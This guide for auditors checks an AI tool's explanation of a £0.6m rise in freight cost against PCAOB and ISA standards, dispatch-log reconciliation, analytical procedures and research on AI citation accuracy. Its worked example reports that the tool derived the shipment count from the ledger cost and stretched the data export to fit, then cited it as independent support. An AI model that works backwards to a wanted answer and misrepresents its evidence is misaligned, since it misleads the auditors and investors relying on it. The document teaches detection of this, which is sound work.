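In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents auditors of US public companies, asked the PCAOB's acting chair for a one-year delay to paragraph .10A alone. The Center argued that the requirement was too unclear to implement and that some readings of it would bring significant costs without matching benefits. Some member firms doubted that they could comply in time. The Center also noted that the SEC had called for guidance when it approved the amendments in August 2024, and that none had appeared. The Center did not estimate the costs, and part of its complaint was that nobody could do so without knowing what the paragraph required.

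The PCAOB replied in September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The statement kept both the wording and the date, but said that an auditor may not need separate tests of the information or the controls, depending on the risk of material misstatement, the importance of the information to the auditor's plan, and the results of other procedures. If the auditor concludes from these factors that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the absence of separate tests as a breach.

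The staff guidance gives supplier invoices as an example that meets this condition. In that example, the expenses are many small transactions with unrelated suppliers, the risk is lower, and the company stores the invoices exactly as they arrive. The auditor still has to understand the source of the invoices and the company's process.

The statement removes much of the firms' worry about having to test every electronic document. Some uncertainty remains, because the statement is a promise about inspections and enforcement and doesn't change the text of the rule. Firms also have to judge what counts as remote. An auditor of the freight cost might use the exception for ordinary carrier invoices that the company stores unchanged. The exception would be hard to use for delivery data that the company converts and edits, especially if the whole explanation of a £0.6m increase depended on that data.

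### When the company ran the AI tool

If the company's finance team produced the freight sentence with its own AI tool and sent it to the auditor, the sentence and the tables behind it need the same tests as any other information produced by the entity. Asking the finance team whether the answer is right would only be inquiry. A pair of percentages probably also wouldn't meet the requirement for sufficient precision and detail, so the auditor should ask for the underlying records.

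Controls are harder to rely on with an AI tool than with older software. An ordinary program applies the same rule each time, so an auditor who has tested an automated control and the controls over program changes has good reason to expect the same result next month. A language model may treat the same record differently on two runs, and its supplier may update it without the company noticing. The draft revision of ISA 330, the standard on responding to risks, includes guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. For a single claim, getting the records from the original system and testing the figures directly will often take less work than testing the controls.

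Another problem is that the company has an interest in the answer. A finance team could ask its tool for an explanation ten times and forward the most reassuring one. The figures in that answer might all be accurate, so an auditor should consider bias separately from accuracy. One remedy is to ask for the full set of records and decide independently which ones matter.

If the company's tool also used files from carriers, paragraph .10A applies to any of those files the auditor uses as evidence. The auditor still has to ask how the company handled the carriers' delivery data, even though the company used AI.

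### When the tool used the web

An AI tool with web access might add that "carriers kept their prices unchanged this year". Much of the material behind such a statement comes from what the existing ISA 500 calls an *external information source*, an outside person or organisation whose information is suitable for a broad range of users, such as a central bank, a statistics office or a pricing service. Auditors must consider the relevance and reliability of this information as they would any other.

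XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), New Zealand's edition of the existing standard, lists factors that may be important, including the source's authority and track record, the company's ability to influence the source, the methods used to produce the information, any disclaimers, and other information that contradicts it. Judged on these factors, a transport price index from a national statistics office would be far more reliable than a freight broker's blog, particularly if the company is one of the broker's clients.

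The external information source is whoever published the page, not the AI tool, so an auditor who wants to rely on the statement about prices has to find the page, read it, and judge its publisher. The auditor also needs to check the page's date, since a carrier may have replaced last year's prices with this year's. Relevance can be a bigger problem than reliability. An official index may correctly show that average prices were flat even though this company's main carrier raised its prices by 6%. The company's contracts and invoices would be better evidence of what it paid.

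The auditor needs to do more work when the risk of misstatement is higher or the information is more important. The auditor may compare the information with another independent source or ask the publisher about its methods. When only one credible provider exists, as with an official inflation rate, checking the figure against the provider's website may be enough. If the auditor has no sufficient basis for considering the information's reliability and cannot get the evidence another way, the result may be a limitation on the scope of the audit, which can affect the auditor's opinion.

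US rules lead to a similar result. An investor group asked the PCAOB to extend its new requirements to digital information held outside the company, but the Board declined because AS 1105 already requires all audit evidence to be reliable. That general requirement therefore covers a web page that the auditor's tool retrieves directly, but paragraph .10A does not. If the company had downloaded the same page and sent the file to the auditor, both would apply.

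### Reconcile the dispatch log

In the freight example, the auditor's tool counted this year's shipments from a 112,000-row file exported from the company's shipping system. The warehouse also keeps a dispatch log, a numbered list of outgoing shipments. The file and the log are both information produced by the entity, so the auditor has to test the count for accuracy and completeness.

The auditor first compares the dates the records cover. The ledger covers 1 January to 31 December, and the log lists 106,000 shipments between those dates. The exported file also starts on 1 January but runs until 21 January of the following year.

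| Reconciliation | Shipments |
|---|---:|
| Rows in the file the tool used | 112,000 |
| Less shipments dated 1 to 21 January of the following year | 6,000 |
| Shipments in the ledger period, in agreement with the dispatch log | 106,000 |

The extra rows are plausible because 106,000 shipments a year is about 290 a day, or roughly 6,100 in three weeks.

Next, the auditor checks the log for gaps in its numbering. The year's first shipment is number 400,001 and its last is number 506,040, so the log should contain:

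506,040 − 400,001 + 1 = 106,040 shipments

It contains 106,000, so 40 numbers are missing. Warehouse staff explain that the system moves cancelled shipments from the log to a separate list. The auditor obtains the list, finds the same 40 numbers on it and checks that no carrier billed the company for any of them, because a bill could mean the company sent the goods after all.

The auditor should compare the shipment numbers themselves and not only the totals, because if the log also contained 40 duplicate entries, it would have 106,040 rows and appear complete. A sequence check also cannot find a shipment that never received a number, such as goods that a supplier sent straight to a customer at the company's expense. To look for these, the auditor can trace a selection of collections and deliveries from the carriers' own records to the log. To test whether the logged shipments took place,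 the auditor can vouch a selection of log entries to proof of delivery.

The auditor then runs the same checks on last year's log, which covers the right twelve months, counts shipments in the same way and confirms the figure of 100,000. Shipments therefore rose 6%, not the 12% the AI tool stated. The apparent match between shipments and cost came from three extra weeks of data.

The recorded £5.6m may still be right, and the auditor can use the tested count to calculate what freight should have cost. But under AS 1105, an auditor who finds inconsistent evidence has to resolve the inconsistency and determine its effect on the rest of the audit. So the auditor should find out whether January's freight bills also went into this year's ledger, which would make the recorded cost too high. If the company uses the same exported file to record its sales, some of January's sales may be in this year's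 revenue too.

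## Test the claim against an independent expectation

The dispatch log gives the auditor a tested count of 106,000 shipments. The auditor can multiply it by the price per shipment to predict what freight should have cost, then compare the result with the £5.6m in the ledger. This is a *substantive analytical procedure*, a test that compares a recorded amount with the auditor's own expectation. The AI tool never made a prediction that could have turned out wrong, so its sentence is not the result of such a test, although it looks like one.

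The international standard is ISA 520, and New Zealand's equivalent, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 520, Analytical Procedures* (2026), sets out the steps. The auditor decides whether the procedure suits the assertion, evaluates the data, develops an expectation precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, decides how large a difference to accept, and investigates anything larger. The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, is much the same.

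### Why cost should follow shipments

Every expectation needs a plausible and predictable relationship between data. Here, freight cost equals the number of shipments times the price per shipment. The PCAOB wants auditors to understand why a relationship should hold, because data sometimes appear related when they are not.

A contract is a good reason to expect a relationship between two amounts. The Center for Audit Quality (2024) gives the example of a loan, where interest equals the rate times the debt, which the auditor can confirm by reading the loan agreement. Likewise, if sales staff earn a flat commission, the auditor can read the commission policy.

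For freight, the auditor reads the carriers' contracts. The company's four carriers all charge a flat £51 per shipment this year, up from £50 last year. Because the rate is flat, it doesn't matter that a parcel and a pallet each count as one shipment. If the carriers charged by weight, the number of shipments would explain much less of the cost.

Predictability varies a lot between accounts. XRB's edition says that these procedures generally suit large volumes of transactions that are predictable over time. For example, an auditor can predict the rent from a block of flats by multiplying the number of flats by the rent and allowing for vacancies. A comparison of gross margins (the share of sales revenue left after the cost of the goods) gives weaker support for a revenue figure. The PCAOB adds that costs at managers' discretion can be less predictable, since a manager can postpone advertising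 until next year. In the public sector there may be little connection between revenue and spending, so auditors may have to use relationships such as the cost per kilometre of road.

The method can reveal omissions that checking individual records would miss. For example, a missing carrier invoice leaves nothing in the ledger to check, but it makes the recorded cost lower than expected.

### Two figures from outside the freight account

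Besides the usual tests of reliability, the PCAOB asks whether a company's internal data come from staff who are not responsible for the amount under audit, and whether the expectation draws on a variety of sources.

The freight figures are a fairly good basis for an independent expectation. Warehouse staff keep the dispatch log, finance staff record the freight cost, and the auditor has tested the log. The £51 comes from contracts that the carriers signed. The auditor should still ask for records of any amendments or surcharges, because contract prices that were correct in January may be out of date by October.

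A budget would be a weaker source. XRB's edition tells auditors to consider whether the company set its budget as an expected result or a goal. If managers set an ambitious freight budget to encourage savings, a cost above it may be correct.

The auditor can now calculate the expectation:

106,000 shipments × £51 = £5,406,000

It is best to save this figure before returning to the ledger, because an auditor who has £5.6m in mind can easily find reasons to add surcharges and express deliveries until the two figures agree.

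### Why the tool's figures had to agree

The AI tool's log shows how the three extra weeks got into its shipment file. The tool started with the ledger's £5.6m, divided it by last year's average of £50 and got 112,000 shipments. It then extended the dates of its export from the shipping system until the file had 112,000 rows, so the file ran to 21 January.

The 12% is circular because the tool calculated the shipments from the cost and then used them to explain the cost. If the company had mistakenly recorded a cost of £6.5m, the same method would have produced 130,000 shipments, and the tool could have written that cost rose 30% because shipments rose 30%. This method would show no difference however large the error in the ledger.

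In June 2024, the PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2305 that would bar auditors from developing an expectation from the company's amount or from information based on that amount (PCAOB, 2024). The PCAOB calls this practice circular auditing.

Two major respondents disliked the wording of the ban but did not oppose the ban itself. EY (2024), one of the largest audit firms, thought auditors would read "company's amount" too broadly and stop using other company figures, such as current revenue when predicting the cost of goods sold. The Center for Audit Quality wanted the PCAOB to make clear that an auditor may predict interest from a debt balance that the lender has confirmed, or payroll cost from last year's audited cost per employee and this year's headcount.

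An auditor can tell the cases apart by asking whether the expectation would change if someone altered the recorded amount. Changing the interest expense in the ledger would not change the debt that the lender confirmed, but changing the freight cost would have changed the tool's count of shipments.

An expectation can pass this test and still share an error with the amount. If a company records three weeks of January's sales and the related cost of goods in the prior year, the usual ratio between them will look normal. The PCAOB's existing standard helps with both problems because, under it, auditors obtain assurance from expectations developed from data "derived from other sources". The tool's explanation therefore fails under the current rules too.

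### How precise the expectation has to be

An expectation is precise if it is likely to be close to the correct amount. ISA 520 requires enough precision to identify a misstatement that could be material, alone or together with others. The £5,406,000 expectation is quite precise because the contract rate is flat. If the log were wrong by 100 shipments, the expectation would change by only £5,100.

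Suppose instead that the carriers charged by weight and the auditor could only estimate the average rate at £51, give or take £1.50. The uncertainty in the expectation would be:

106,000 × £1.50 = £159,000

That is more than the performance materiality of £150,000, so the uncertainty could mask an error worth finding. For example, if the true average rate were £49.50, the correct cost would be £5,247,000. A ledger overstated by £180,000 would total £5,427,000, only £21,000 above the expectation, and the auditor would probably accept it. If the true rate were £52.50, a correct ledger would total £5,565,000, and the auditor would waste time investigating a £159,000 difference.

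More detail can help. The PCAOB says that expectations developed at a detailed level generally have a better chance of revealing a given error, and that monthly comparisons are usually more effective than annual ones. Suppose that each of the four carriers handles 26,500 shipments and the auditor estimates a separate rate for each, still with an uncertainty of £1.50. The uncertainty per carrier is £39,750. If the four errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The uncertainty in the total grows with the square root of the number of carriers:

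£39,750 × √4 = £79,500

If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction by the same amount, the uncertainty is 4 × £39,750 = £159,000, and the split has gained nothing. This could happen if the auditor misjudged a fuel surcharge that every carrier applies, or took all four rates from one faulty spreadsheet. Between these extremes, the total depends on the correlation *r* between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they move together:

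uncertainty = £39,750 × √(4 + 12*r*)

A correlation of 0.5 gives about £126,000, so moderately related errors remove more than half of the gain.

The table shows the practical effect as the chance of finding an error. It assumes that the auditor investigates differences above £120,000, that the stated uncertainty covers 95% of cases, and that the errors follow a bell curve.

| | One average rate | Four carriers, independent errors |
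|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty in the expectation | £159,000 | £79,500 |
| Chance of investigating a £180,000 error | 77% | 93% |
| Chance of investigating a correct ledger | 14% | 0.3% |

Even with the better expectation, the auditor would miss the error about one time in fourteen. To be certain of catching a £150,000 error with a £120,000 threshold, the auditor would need an expectation within £30,000 of the correct amount, which means knowing the rate to within about 28p. Few accounts can be predicted that precisely, which is one reason auditors combine analytical procedures with other tests.

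Splitting the year into months can help even more when an error falls in a single month. If December had about 9,000 shipments, its freight should have cost about £459,000, and an uncertainty of £1.50 in the rate would change that estimate by only £13,500. A £180,000 error in December is 39% of the month's cost but only 3% of the year's. Monthly figures would do much less to reveal an overcharge of £15,000 a month, which also adds up to £180,000 over the year.

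### How large a difference to accept

The threshold is the largest difference from the expectation that the auditor accepts without investigation. In the freight example the auditor sets it at £120,000. This is £30,000 below performance materiality, which leaves some room for imprecision in the expectation.

The current rules do not set a maximum threshold. Under XRB's edition, materiality and the assurance the auditor wants influence the threshold, and a higher risk calls for a lower one. The PCAOB says materiality is the main influence, and the auditor must consider whether errors in several places could add up to an unacceptable amount.

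The August 2026 draft of ISA 520 would cap the threshold at performance materiality, according to AUASB's summary, so the highest threshold permitted for freight would be £150,000. An auditor who now sets the threshold at £195,000, just below materiality, would accept the £194,000 difference in this example without asking anyone about it.

The PCAOB's 2024 proposal had a similar cap, *tolerable misstatement*, the US counterpart of performance materiality. The Center for Audit Quality objected to a fixed limit, arguing that a higher threshold could be appropriate when the auditor combines the procedure with other tests or applies it separately to parts of an account, such as locations or product lines.

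EY would have kept the cap only where the analytical procedure is the sole substantive test of a risk. It cited Glover, Prawitt and Drake (2015), who considered a strict limit sensible when the procedure is meant to give a high level of assurance by itself. EY reasoned that a rough test still narrows down what other tests have to find. With a threshold of £300,000, for example, a reasonably precise comparison would probably reveal the largest errors, and a sample of invoices could deal with those between £150,000 and £300,000. EY feared that the cap would stop auditors from using analytical procedures alongside other tests in this way.

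EY's argument seems sound for combinations of tests. The Center's point about parts of an account is harder to accept, because the differences allowed for each part can add up. If the auditor allowed £160,000 for each of the four carriers, errors totalling up to £640,000 could pass. An auditor who splits an account usually needs a lower threshold for each part.

The international draft may avoid most of EY's problem through its definitions. It separates substantive analytical procedures, which must meet the cap, from other analytical procedures. The AUASB notes that a procedure outside the stricter definition could still contribute evidence when combined with tests of details or controls. An auditor could therefore use the £300,000 comparison as supporting evidence, though not as a substantive analytical procedure. The threshold is one of four topics on which the IAASB is surveying investors,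 lenders and other users of accounts.

### What happened to the PCAOB's proposal

The PCAOB has not adopted its 2024 proposal on substantive analytical procedures. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the board's new leaders had dropped almost all pending projects, keeping only research on audit technology. The PCAOB updated its agenda again on 30 September 2026, according to its *All Academics Updates* page. In mid-November, the projects listed in its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* did not include substantive analytical procedures.

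The PCAOB doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal. Its project page still describes the comment period, which ended in August 2024, as open. For now, US auditors follow the existing AS 2305, which the PCAOB adopted on an interim basis in 2003. PCAOB staff also plan guidance on how companies and auditors use what the agenda calls "super intelligence".

The proposal would also have required auditors to examine information from external sources whenever an account depends on it, as freight cost depends on carriers' invoices. EY thought this could apply to substantially all accounts, and both EY and the Center asked the PCAOB to drop the requirement. Even without it, an auditor of the freight cost would have good reason to look at the invoices once the figures disagreed.

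### Investigating the £194,000

The ledger's unrounded total is £5,600,000, so the difference is:

£5,600,000 − £5,406,000 = £194,000

This difference exceeds the £120,000 threshold, so the auditor has to investigate. The existing ISA 520 requires the auditor to ask management, obtain evidence relevant to management's answers, and perform other procedures as necessary. The PCAOB also suggests reconsidering the expectation. If nobody can explain the difference, the auditor must use other procedures to find out whether it is a misstatement, and should treat the unexplained difference as a possible sign of higher risk. The draft ISA 520 would say more directly that auditors investigate to determine whether a misstatement exists.

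The auditor first checks the contracts for surcharges and finds none. The finance manager says that the company kept its December books open until the middle of January and recorded the carrier invoices that had arrived by then. That answer needs support from the records, so the auditor lists the invoices that the company posted to December after the year end and compares them with the dispatch log. Invoices totalling £180,000 are for shipments in January. At £51 per shipment, they cover about 3,500 shipments, or roughly the first twelve days of the month.

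These invoices belong in the next year's accounts. Without them, freight cost was £5,420,000, which is £14,000 above the expectation. The remaining difference is about 13p per shipment and well below the threshold, so the auditor can accept it without further explanation.

The auditor should also look for December shipments missing from the ledger. If the company had also left out £100,000 of December bills, the difference would have been only £94,000 and the auditor would not have investigated. The auditor can trace a selection of the last weeks' shipments from the dispatch log to recorded invoices.

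The auditor can now explain almost all of the £600,000 increase that the tool attributed to extra shipments:

| Cause | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| More shipments | 6,000 × £50 | £300,000 |
| Higher contract rate | 106,000 × £1 | £106,000 |
| January invoices recorded in December | Sum of the invoices | £180,000 |
| Unexplained | Remainder | £14,000 |
| Total increase | £5,600,000 − £5,000,000 | £600,000 |

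Extra shipments account for half of the increase. A supportable version of the tool's sentence would be that freight cost rose about 8% to £5.42m, mostly because shipments rose 6% and the contract rate rose 2%. The recorded £5.6m is £180,000 too high, so the tool's conclusion that it is reasonable is also wrong.

### Why £180,000 matters when materiality is £200,000

The £180,000 error is too large to ignore, even though it is £20,000 below materiality. It exceeds performance materiality, and a £30,000 error in the same direction elsewhere would bring the total above materiality, to £210,000.

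Auditors also have to allow for errors they have not found. After accepting a known error of £180,000, the auditor could tolerate only £20,000 of further errors in the same direction across the accounts. No ordinary sample of invoices can give confidence that undetected errors are that small. The simplest remedy is for the company to correct the entry, which leaves the full £200,000 for undetected errors.

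The cause of the error may matter more than the amount. If staff recorded January's freight in December, they may have done the same with other bills or with January's sales. Both would need testing, since an error in sales could be much larger than the freight error. The freight error also overstates what the company owes its carriers at the year end by £180,000.

The annual comparison can miss this kind of mistake if it happens every year. Suppose that last year the company had also recorded £180,000 of the following January's invoices early. This year's ledger would then be missing those invoices at the start and include £180,000 too much at the end. The two errors would cancel in the annual cost, and the difference from the expectation would be £14,000. The debts to carriers would still be wrong, so an auditor who wants assurance about them needs to test the invoices around the year end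 directly.

### When a model builds the expectation

An AI tool could do better than the one in the example by predicting the cost before seeing the recorded amount. The PCAOB standard allows analytical procedures that range from simple comparisons to complex models, and the international standard allows advanced statistical techniques. The Center for Audit Quality expects detailed data and new technology to make some of these procedures almost as precise as tests of individual items.

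A machine learning model that predicts monthly freight cost from shipments, weights and fuel prices still needs a plausible relationship between those inputs and cost. An auditor can measure its precision by training it on some audited months and comparing its predictions with the actual costs in others. Suppose its typical error is £20,000 a month. If the errors are independent, the typical error over a year is £20,000 × √12, or about £69,000. If the model overpredicts by £20,000 every month, the annual error is £240,000. The auditor should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size, and use test months that resemble the current year. A model trained before a carrier changed its prices will tend to be wrong in the same direction throughout the year.

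Past ledgers are also a risky source of training data. If the company has recorded early January freight invoices in December for years, the model will learn that freight costs are high in December and low in January. Its expectation will include the error, so the recorded amount will look normal.

When using a language model, the auditor should also keep the current ledger balance out of its instructions and files until it has produced the expectation, because a model that has the balance can work backwards from it, as the tool in the example did. It helps to have the model write out a formula with named inputs. The auditor can then test each input in "106,000 × £51" and work out how much an error in either would matter, which gives a basis for judging the prediction's precision that £5.4m alone would not.

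### Significant risks need other tests too

A *significant risk* is one that the auditor places near the top of the range of possible risks, for example because managers have a motive to falsify a figure. The PCAOB says substantive analytical procedures alone are unlikely to be sufficient for such a risk, and US auditors must also perform *tests of details*, which examine individual transactions or balances. The international rule requires tests of details when the auditor responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures alone. The IAASB's draft ISA 330 would keep this rule, on the grounds that analytical procedures are insufficient by themselves.

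Managers can sometimes override controls and adjust the accounts directly. The PCAOB warns that such adjustments can create artificial relationships between figures, so analytical procedures alone are not well suited to detecting fraud. A finance director who knew that the auditor expected freight costs of about £5.4m could move £194,000 from freight to another cost account, and the comparison would show no difference.

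The Center for Audit Quality wants the PCAOB to reconsider its restriction as technology improves. It argues that the quality of the evidence matters more than whether auditors classify a procedure as analytical or as a test of details. This argument has some merit, since a comparison of every shipment with its contract price and invoice has features of both. But the Center presented such comparisons as a possibility for the near future, and the freight comparison is much cruder because it uses only one count and one rate. If the auditor had assessed freight as a significant risk, they would have needed to examine a selection of invoices and delivery records even if the ledger had shown £5,406,000.

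Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, whatever the risk. AUASB says the draft ISA 330 would remove this requirement and allow tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances where the risk is not at the higher end. An auditor of a company with strong freight controls might then skip the comparison of cost with shipments. The draft ISA 520 would partly guard against this by requiring auditors to consider whether inconsistent results from analytical procedures at the planning stage affect their risk assessment. Freight cost rising 12% while shipments rose 6% would be such a result.

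## Check whether the citations support the claim

Many AI tools attach citations that link their statements to the passages or records behind them. Suppose the freight sentence had two citations, one linking "£5.6m" to the freight account in the ledger and one linking "shipments rose 12%" to the file exported from the shipping system. An auditor following them would find a balance of £5,600,000 and a file with 112,000 rows. Both records are real and their figures match the sentence, yet shipments rose only 6% and the recorded cost is £180,000 too high.

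Citations still save time, because the auditor does not have to search for the source. How much a citation proves depends partly on how the tool produced it.

### How tools produce citations

Tools make citations in four main ways, and software can guarantee something different about each.

| How the tool makes the citation | What software can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The model writes it along with the answer | Nothing |
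| The model gives the identifier of a retrieved passage | The passage exists and the model received it |
| The tool copies an exact quotation | The quoted words are in the document |
| A separate step attaches it afterwards | The source exists and resembles the statement |

A model that writes its own citations produces them word by word, like the rest of its text. It can give a plausible author, title and page number for a document that does not exist, and such references have appeared in published reports. Searching for documents first reduces this risk, but the model can still cite the wrong document for a statement.

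Other tools give passages fixed identifiers, as in the FRC's board-minutes example. A search step retrieves passages that look relevant, the model adds their identifiers to its answer, and a program rejects any identifier that is not on the list. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested this approach in a tool that sorts money-laundering alerts. A language model alone scored 0.62 for valid citations and 0.54 for whether the evidence supported its reasons. Retrieval raised the scores to 0.96 and 0.83. The full system, with evidence identifiers and a program that rejected invalid ones, reached 0.98 and 0.88, so unsupported reasons were still a problem even though almost all the citations were valid.

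The search step also makes mistakes. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) tested an ordinary keyword search on 145 questions about company filings, and 73 of the 435 passages it selected (16.8%) came from another company's filing. For a question about Amazon, the top result was a page from Nike's annual report, which scored 31.59 against 31.58 for the correct Amazon page. A system that linked every page to its company never made this mistake, but it selected Amazon pages from 2017 for a question about 2019. All of these pages exist, so a program that only checks whether identifiers are real would accept them.

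*FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a tool for financial questions that rejects any draft containing a number that does not appear in the tool's computed notes. Its software does not check whether a note belongs to the company in the question, or whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

A tool that quotes its sources can compare each quotation with the document, character by character. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Citations service, for example, returns the exact position of the cited text. Without that comparison, a model can alter the words inside the quotation marks.

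When a tool adds citations after the model has written an answer, it looks for text that resembles each statement. Resemblance is a weak test, since "freight rose because of volume" and "freight did not rise because of volume" share almost all their words. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing on four datasets. It found a consistent trade-off between how many statements have a citation and how often the citations are correct. Search quality mattered most under both approaches.

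An auditor cannot always tell from the output how a tool chose its citations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that decides whether people are eligible under legislation. The model tags each criterion with a clause of the law, but when it omits a tag or uses an invalid one, the software attaches the most similar clause instead. Auditors may want to ask a tool's supplier whether it has a fallback like this and whether the output marks the citations that came from it.

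### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that have a supporting citation.

Suppose an AI tool writes a report on a company's leases. The report contains 40 statements that need support. Of these, 36 have one citation each, and 30 of those citations support the statement.

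precision = 30 ÷ 36 = 83%

recall = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Ten statements therefore lack support. Four have no citation, which the auditor can see at a glance. The other six have a citation that doesn't support them, and the auditor has to open the sources to find these. If the tool deleted those six citations, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 75%. If it instead added an unsupportive citation to each of the four uncited statements, every statement would have a citation, but precision would fall to 75%.

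Both measures depend on what counts as support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, accepts a citation if the source supports some key points of the statement. Under that test, a contract that allows price rises of up to 5% could count as support for the statement that prices rose 5%. An auditor needs support for the whole statement. If six of the 30 good citations in the lease report supported only part of their statement, precision on this stricter test would be 24 ÷ 36, or 67%, and recall would be 60%.

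By 2021, Rashkin and colleagues had proposed a way to measure whether text is attributable to its sources, and Liu and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI search engines in 2023. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), precision and recall for individual claims come from work by Gao and colleagues, also in 2023. Later studies have changed the definitions, so percentages from different studies are rarely comparable.

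### Support and actual use

A source can support a statement that the tool took from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then look through its documents for one that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

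Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from supplied documents, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without any context to other documents, and asked the questions again. The model now cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

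The 12% is easier to interpret than the other two figures because a relevant document may already have supported the phrase. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, and they acknowledge that adding text may change how the model reaches its answer. Their experiment still shows that a model can cite a document merely because it contains the right words. They consider citations from a separate matching step unfaithful by design, since that step is unconnected to how the model wrote the answer. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), other methods trace the sources from signals inside the model but require more computing.

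An auditor who has checked that a document supports a statement may not care where the tool got the statement. For that one statement, correctness is enough. Faithfulness matters more when the auditor treats two cited records as separate support. In the freight example, the tool cited the shipping file for the number of shipments, but it had calculated the number from the ledger and then extended the file's dates to fit. The two citations therefore wrongly suggest that the ledger and the shipping system agree independently.

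One condition Wallat and colleagues set for a faithful citation is that the model should change its answer, or find another basis for it, if the relevant information in the cited document changes. An auditor could test this by deleting 6,000 of the year's shipments from a copy of the data. The freight tool would extend the dates further until it had 112,000 rows again, and would still report a 12% rise.

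### Tests on financial documents

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each answer had to include the figure, its scale (such as millions), the page and a word-for-word quotation. A program then checked that the model had received the cited page, that the quotation was on it and that the figure was in the quotation. The answer key came from the machine-readable tags that companies put in their filings.

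The best model answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence on its first attempt, and the worst answered 17.1%. Depending on the model and its settings, 16 to 167 of the 1,000 answers gave a wrong figure but still passed every check. On first attempts, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, and another 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line. For instance, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, a model quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but answered −2,874 (in millions) where the answer key had 3,145.

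The same thing could happen with a ledger report in thousands of pounds. If freight appeared as 5,600, a tool could quote the line exactly and still report a cost of £5,600 instead of £5.6 million. Nandula suggests also requiring tools to quote the column heading and the statement of units.

Nandula's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so leading models would probably make fewer errors. An AI assistant also did the quality review of the questions. The kinds of error are more useful to an auditor than the rates, because they show what the auditor would miss by checking only the quotation.

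In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies, using only official filings and related documents. The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and had a program compare each claim with those sources. The sources contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

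If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a memo contains at least one wrong claim is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If errors were independent, the agent based on the model Qwen, with about 53 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.19%, would have at least one error in 47% of its memos. The study found 41%. OpenAI's Codex, with 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, would have at least one in about two thirds of its memos, but the study found 37%. Codex's errors clustered, so a memo with any contradicted claim had three on average. An auditor who finds one bad citation therefore has a reason to check the others more closely.

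People reviewed 200 of the claims the program marked as contradicted and agreed with it on 188. The paper leaves blank the results of its review of claims the program marked as verified, so it is unclear how many errors the program missed. The program fully verified only 37% to 47% of the claims. Most of the rest were partly verified, could not be resolved or were not factual claims.

### Tests on research agents

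Research agents search for sources over many steps and then write a report with citations. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same subject as the statement, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

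When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for factual support fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Almost all the links still worked, so an auditor who checked only that they opened would have missed the decline.

The scores may be somewhat harsh. A language model did the judging, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which the agent may not have intended. All three companies have since released newer models. The study did not cover tools that cite a company's internal documents, as most audit tools do.

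In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents that were publicly available in August 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in research mode, 79% of the citations were accurate, and 12.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source. For Perplexity's research agent, the figures were 58% and 97.5%. That agent gave only about one citation for every five statements, so an auditor could learn little about the rest of the text by checking them. You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two thirds of them uncited. A long list of sources is therefore poor evidence that the tool used them.

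These figures also come from a language model acting as judge. Its decisions about support correlated at 0.62 with those of human reviewers, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

AI agents that report on their own experiments can cite a real number from the wrong result. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, wrote a program that looks for the evidence behind each number, checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right result, and compares the match with other nearby numbers that might fit. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It could certify only some claims, so a program like this could clear the easier figures and leave the rest for a person.

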